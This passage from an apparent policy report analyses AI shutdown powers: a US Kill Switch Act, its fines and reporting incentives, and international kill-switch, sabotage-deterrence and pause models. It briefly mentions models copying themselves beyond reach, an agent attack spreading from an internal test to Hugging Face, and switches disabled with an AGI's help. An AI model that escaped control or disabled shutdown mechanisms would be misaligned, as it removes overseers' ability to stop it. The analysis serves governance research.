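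The developer would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct control of the developer's servers. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests this can work quickly when a company runs a model on servers it controls. The order would not work for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, or one that has copied itself elsewhere.

The bill might not have covered the attack that inspired it. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and a covered system is one the company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of OpenAI's agents, which involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the attack left the test once it reached another company's systems, but the bill still might not cover the unreleased model. If the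 bill covered all tests, developers would have less reason to run dangerous ones, which help them find faults before a model reaches the public. A narrower exclusion could protect tests only while they stayed inside the developer's own systems.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber from January.

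A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development, it could apply to the kind of unreleased model that the Kill Switch Act leaves out.

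### Whether the fines would be enough

The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day ($7.3 billion over a year) for defying an emergency order. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

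| Developer | Annual revenue | A year of maximum fines, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that the bill would cover | $0.5 billion | 1,460% |
| Anthropic | More than $65 billion | About 11% |
| OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | About 10% |

For the smallest developer, the fines for defying an order for 25 days would equal a year's revenue. Anthropic, which takes in about $178 million a day, would cover the daily fine in under three hours. If it were ordered to shut down a model that brought in more than 11 per cent of its revenue, the revenue from keeping the model running would exceed the fines.

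A company would gain less by disobeying than the model's revenue, because running a model is expensive. If Anthropic kept 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after subtracting the costs a shutdown would save, the fine would exceed the gain unless the model brought in more than about 37 per cent of the company's revenue. A flagship model might well bring in that much. A fine set as a share of revenue, like the EU's, would not weaken as a deterrent as companies grew.

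Companies would also consider risks other than the fine. Officials could check compliance through audits, operating data and on-site inspections, so defiance would be hard to hide. The government might ask a court to order compliance, and managers who ignored the order would risk being held in contempt. Officials could also send another export-control letter, backed by the threat of prison. Open defiance for a year therefore seems unlikely, whatever the fine.

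In many emergencies the developer would want to stop the system as much as the government did. A shutdown order would matter most when they disagreed about the danger, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June, but it would also matter when only the developer knew about an incident. Companies would have 15 days to report one. If reporting late brought the lower fine, a month's delay would cost at most $60 million, while a week's shutdown of all its models would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. If a report had more than about a 5 per cent chance of leading to such a shutdown, delay could be less expensive than reporting on time, even if officials always discovered it. The shutdown power could then discourage the reports that officials need in order to use it, unless companies trusted them to start with milder orders.

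### Too important to shut down

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, then withdrew the remark. Her suggestion prompted a debate about whether AI companies were becoming too big to fail. Sacks, then still at the White House, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five companies building the most advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

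A government that would not rescue a bankrupt developer might still be unwilling to shut down a model that much of the economy used. The Fable 5 case suggests that American officials might be willing to. They took two of the world's best models offline with a letter, and rival products and older models filled the gap, much as Sacks had predicted would happen if a developer went bankrupt.

But it was an easy case because the models were three days old, so few businesses depended on them, and Anthropic could keep selling everything else. In Benson and colleagues' model, threats to break off a relationship may be most credible early on, before the two sides rely on each other. A government that wants developers to fear a shutdown may find it easier to act in the first weeks after a launch than a year later. This would give developers a reason to get their models into wide use quickly.

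It would also be harder to shut down several models at once. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new models, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Bank regulators face a similar problem when many banks fail together and nobody is left to take over their customers. Developers whose models all share a weakness may therefore be safer from a shutdown than a developer whose model is unusually dangerous.

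Political leaders' general views are an unreliable guide to whether they would use a shutdown power. In September Trump rejected AI company leaders' own calls for regulation, saying that strong rules would drive those companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A developer might conclude from this that his administration would never shut down an important model, and Anthropic could have concluded the same from his executive order of 2 June.

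### The fear of misuse

Critics of these powers worry more that officials will use them against companies they dislike than that officials will never use them. Some evidence supports the first worry. A judge had already found signs that the Pentagon's measures were a punishment, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic again in June. Administration officials also attacked a security researcher who had helped Anthropic examine Amazon's findings, calling her a "radical Democrat".

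Other facts suggest that officials were not simply targeting Anthropic. The complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to accept limits too. Officials may have been alarmed by the jailbreak and also glad of a reason to act against Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

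Suspicion alone can weaken deterrence. If a developer thinks an unfriendly administration is as likely to suspend a model with strong safeguards as one with weak ones, fear of suspension gives it no reason to improve its safeguards, and it would do better to spend the money on lobbying. It is in the same position as a baker whose partner can start a shutdown at will. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and lost the model anyway, so other developers could reasonably wonder how much protection such cooperation offers.

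People outside the government might also try to use kill switches. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues most strongly against them. If hospitals and power companies come to rely on a few AI systems, a hacker who could shut them down would have a powerful weapon. The Kill Switch Act reduces this danger somewhat by leaving each switch with its developer instead of creating one for the government to guard. The danger would depend on how well each company protected its switch and whether the backup systems worked.

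The bill's listed triggers and proportionality requirement would make it harder to use the new power as a punishment, but they would not restrict the power that the Commerce Department used in June. A case like Fable 5 would probably fall outside the bill, because jailbreaking a model to find software flaws is misuse by a person, not a system escaping its developer's control. An administration could still try to act against a company by private letter without meeting the bill's conditions, unless Congress or a court decided that using a model over the internet is not an export.

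## Models and proposals for shutdown powers shared between states

The US Commerce Department could stop Anthropic with a letter because Anthropic is an American company. The department has no such authority over another government's AI project, and states have not yet set up a shared shutdown mechanism that would give them that authority. Researchers can therefore study shared shutdown powers only through proposals and mathematical models, and most of the numbers in the models are illustrative.

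### A switch for every founding member

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out a plan for several countries to build AGI together, which he calls closer to work in progress than a finished proposal. The nine founding members would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the world needs their firms to make advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them.

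Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill wants the switches to guard against American defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI. The founders would also split the encrypted model weights between them, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock the weights.

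Voting would not stop such a defection, because enforcing the project's rules would take two-thirds of the votes and everyone except the United States would together have at most 48 per cent. The United States could therefore block any measure against itself, much as Poland and Hungary could protect each other from losing their EU votes. MacAskill's wording suggests that each founder could use the switch alone, which would avoid this veto.

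Suppose the members have spent $1 trillion, MacAskill's estimate of what the largest training run will cost by the end of the decade, and one founder uses the switch, destroying everything they paid for. The United States would lose $520 billion, and each of the other founders about $19 billion on average. A small founder would therefore directly lose little compared with the damage it could do. It might worry more about American retaliation, such as tariffs or the loss of military protection.

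These calculations change as the project nears its goal. If the United States seized the data centres while AGI was still years away, the other founders could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, and would have time to start a rival project. They might prefer that to destroying their own investment. If AGI were weeks away, they could lose their independence by tolerating the seizure. They would also no longer be giving up profits by stopping the project, because a country that had seized it would be unlikely to pay them. Their threat to use the switch should therefore become more credible as AGI gets closer.

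But the United States would also have more to gain from seizing control by then. Suppose the shared project is worth 52 to it, sole control is worth 100 and a shutdown leaves it with nothing. It would keep to the agreement only if it put the chance of a shutdown after a seizure above 48 per cent, ten times the chance needed in the basic game. If it could rebuild after a shutdown and end up with 40, the chance would have to exceed 80 per cent.

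The switch might also fail when the founders needed it, because American engineers, perhaps with the AGI's help, could disable it or copy the weights from a running data centre. A founder that expected this would have a reason to use the switch early, when it could only guess whether the United States meant to defect. Mistakes are also more likely when more founders have a switch. If each of nine founders had a 2 per cent chance a year of stopping the project by mistake, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 17 per cent. A founder with 2 per cent of the equity could also threaten to stop the whole project unless it got better terms.

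MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adds a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A small founder could then no longer extract concessions by threatening the whole project, but the penalty would be weaker. Even if the other eight founders destroyed every chip outside the United States, the Americans would keep half of the project's chips. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, American research would slow by only about 29 per cent.

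### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states could restrain one another without agreeing on a shutdown mechanism. If one state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field, its rivals would sabotage the project. Each state would foresee this and hold back. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The attacks could start with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres. No law gives states this power, and each state could both use it and have it used against them.

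*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against conditions that military scholars have set for deterrence. A state needs to draw a clear limit that its rival must cross to reach the dangerous goal. Hendrycks has suggested setting the limit at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems work on improving AI. MIRI objects that this limit comes very late, so rivals might have too little time to react. AI also speeds up research gradually, which lets a state approach the limit in steps too small to justify an attack.

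Rivals must also be able to see when a state crosses the limit. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding.

It is also uncertain whether a state could stop a project. If a model is damaged, its developers can go back to a saved copy and continue. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 per cent of the machines it could have destroyed. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. These games are a small sample, and no real data centres were at stake.

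A state's willingness to attack depends partly on its ability to stop its rival's project. Suppose it expects to lose 70 if the project succeeds and 30 from retaliation if it attacks. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it has more than about a 43 per cent chance of stopping the project. If sabotage would delay the rival by only a few months, even a frightened state may prefer to spend those months catching up instead.

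Better security could make the threat more dangerous to carry out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, says governments that want MAIM to work could build data centres far from cities and military bases, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then stop a project with less bloodshed, though weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

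The proposal's defenders deny that states need an exact limit. Delaney reports the argument that NATO never specifies what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. Escalating attacks could also show the target where the limit lies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reject the criticism that governments lack the foresight to act. They add that a project whose creators might lose control of it would alarm even allies. If so, a state could have reason to stop a friendly country's project as well as an enemy's.

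Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these estimates, which are one analyst's judgements, give about a 25 per cent chance that the whole mechanism works. The first two imply a 42 per cent chance of a damaging attack, which would deter most ordinary violations but perhaps not an attempt to win lasting dominance.

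MIRI would set the limit much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could more easily see a state crossing that limit and would have more time to stop it. But an earlier limit would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

### A pause that either side can end

The economist Li Gan studied a less violent threat. In Gan's model, two countries agree to stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. If one secretly advances and the other finds out in time, the other can penalise it by restarting its own programme, which returns both to the race. Both countries have the same payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

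| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff from advancing | Payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | – | 2.5 |
| One advances, the other waits | 20% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 | – |

A country that discovers its rival's secret advance gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits. Restarting is the better choice, so its threat to restart is subgame perfect.

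Gan also breaks this comparison into parts. The direct loss from restarting is 0.6 greater than from waiting, and restarting raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Each country values survival without strategic control at 1, so the added danger takes away another 0.2, for a total loss of 0.8. In return, the country regains half of the strategic control. Full control is worth 4, and the country has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy its half, so the expected gain is 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2. This exceeds the loss, so restarting is worthwhile.

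The threat to race fails if racing is too dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, a country would rather wait than race if a race carried more than about a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulated AI development scenario, that chance is 80 per cent. At that level, the leading country would not respond to a secret advance by racing, and no amount of monitoring could deter such an advance. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race would be safe enough for the threat to become credible. A worse shared disaster can therefore weaken this threat, because the powerholder has to risk the disaster to carry it out.

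If the threat is credible, even a fairly low chance of discovery can deter a country from advancing in secret. A secret advance brings a country 0.7 more than cooperation if nobody discovers it in time and 1.5 less if somebody does, so a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. At that level, a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors discover cheating in time only if the other country can still respond. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months to catch up. Inspectors then have to find cheating faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause.

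Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, while a one-month delay in restarting would shorten it to 14.8. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. These figures come from chosen inputs, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. Even when the pause could work, the two countries may still race if each expects the other to.

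### When the loser cannot respond

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, is more pessimistic. Tan considers two countries already racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and has a chance *π* of going safely, in which case the prize is worth *V* and the country that comes second gets a share *S* of it. If deployment goes wrong, both countries lose *D*. The country that deploys first gets, on average,

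(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other gets

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cannot affect which position is better. A country prefers to go first whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first country to deploy wins a prize worth 60 and the other gets nothing. If it is not, each country loses 100 in the resulting catastrophe. A country loses 30 on average by deploying first and 50 by coming second, so it deploys. If the catastrophe loss is 1,000 instead, the average losses are 480 and 500, and the country still deploys.

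Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that waits preserves the peace and gets 0. With the first set of numbers, a nuclear attack would be attractive only if success were worth more than 120, and a more destructive war would raise that figure. A nuclear state can also strike back after an attack, but Tan thinks a country could not do so once its rival had deployed a working AGI, because the rival would dominate it in every field.

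The catastrophe does not affect Tan's comparison because he assumes that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, each country would get 0 instead of losing 30. Tan cites Lisa Abraham and colleagues, who found that restraint can be stable before a race begins if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also models two states that can race or pause, and calculates the costs at which a moratorium would serve their own interests, in which case neither would need a threat to make it stop.

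Gan and Tan differ most over what a country can still win once its rival has moved ahead. Gan assumes that a country that discovers cheating in time can recover half of the strategic control. With his other numbers unchanged, restarting is worthwhile only if it recovers more than a third. Tan assumes that the loser's share is close to zero. Restarting would then add cost and danger and recover almost nothing, so the threat to restart would fail in Gan's model too.

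Each assumption may suit a different stage. A country may be able to catch up with a rival that has cheated for two months, but not with one that has already turned its lead into military dominance. Gan finds that if two countries were equal and the smallest lead were decisive, no finite amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Tan also expects monitoring to calm the early stages of a race by showing each country that the other is far from ready. Near the end, monitoring could start a sprint, because a lagging country that sees it is about to lose could deploy an unsafe system first.

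Delaney reports that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. Dozens of warheads could survive, so the losing country could still threaten to retaliate. But its leaders would have to be willing to start a nuclear war over a defeat that had left their people alive.

Tan's main remedy for the final sprint is to share the prize. In the example that sets the harm from a catastrophe at 100, the loser would need to receive about 45 per cent of the prize for neither country to gain by deploying earlier than is best for both together. MacAskill's plan leaves 48 per cent of the equity to participants other than the United States, although Tan's formula assumes two equal rivals. A promise to share helps only if the loser believes the winner will keep it, and a country that dominated all others would have little to fear from breaking it.

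*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a version of Fearon's signalling model to examine how a leading state might convince a rival beforehand that it would not use a decisive advantage against it. The leader signals restraint rather than willingness to fight, to give the rival less reason to attack first. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it afterwards. He suggests that it might instead train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. Like the café owner's automatic device, this would reassure a rival only if it could check that the Americans had kept no override.
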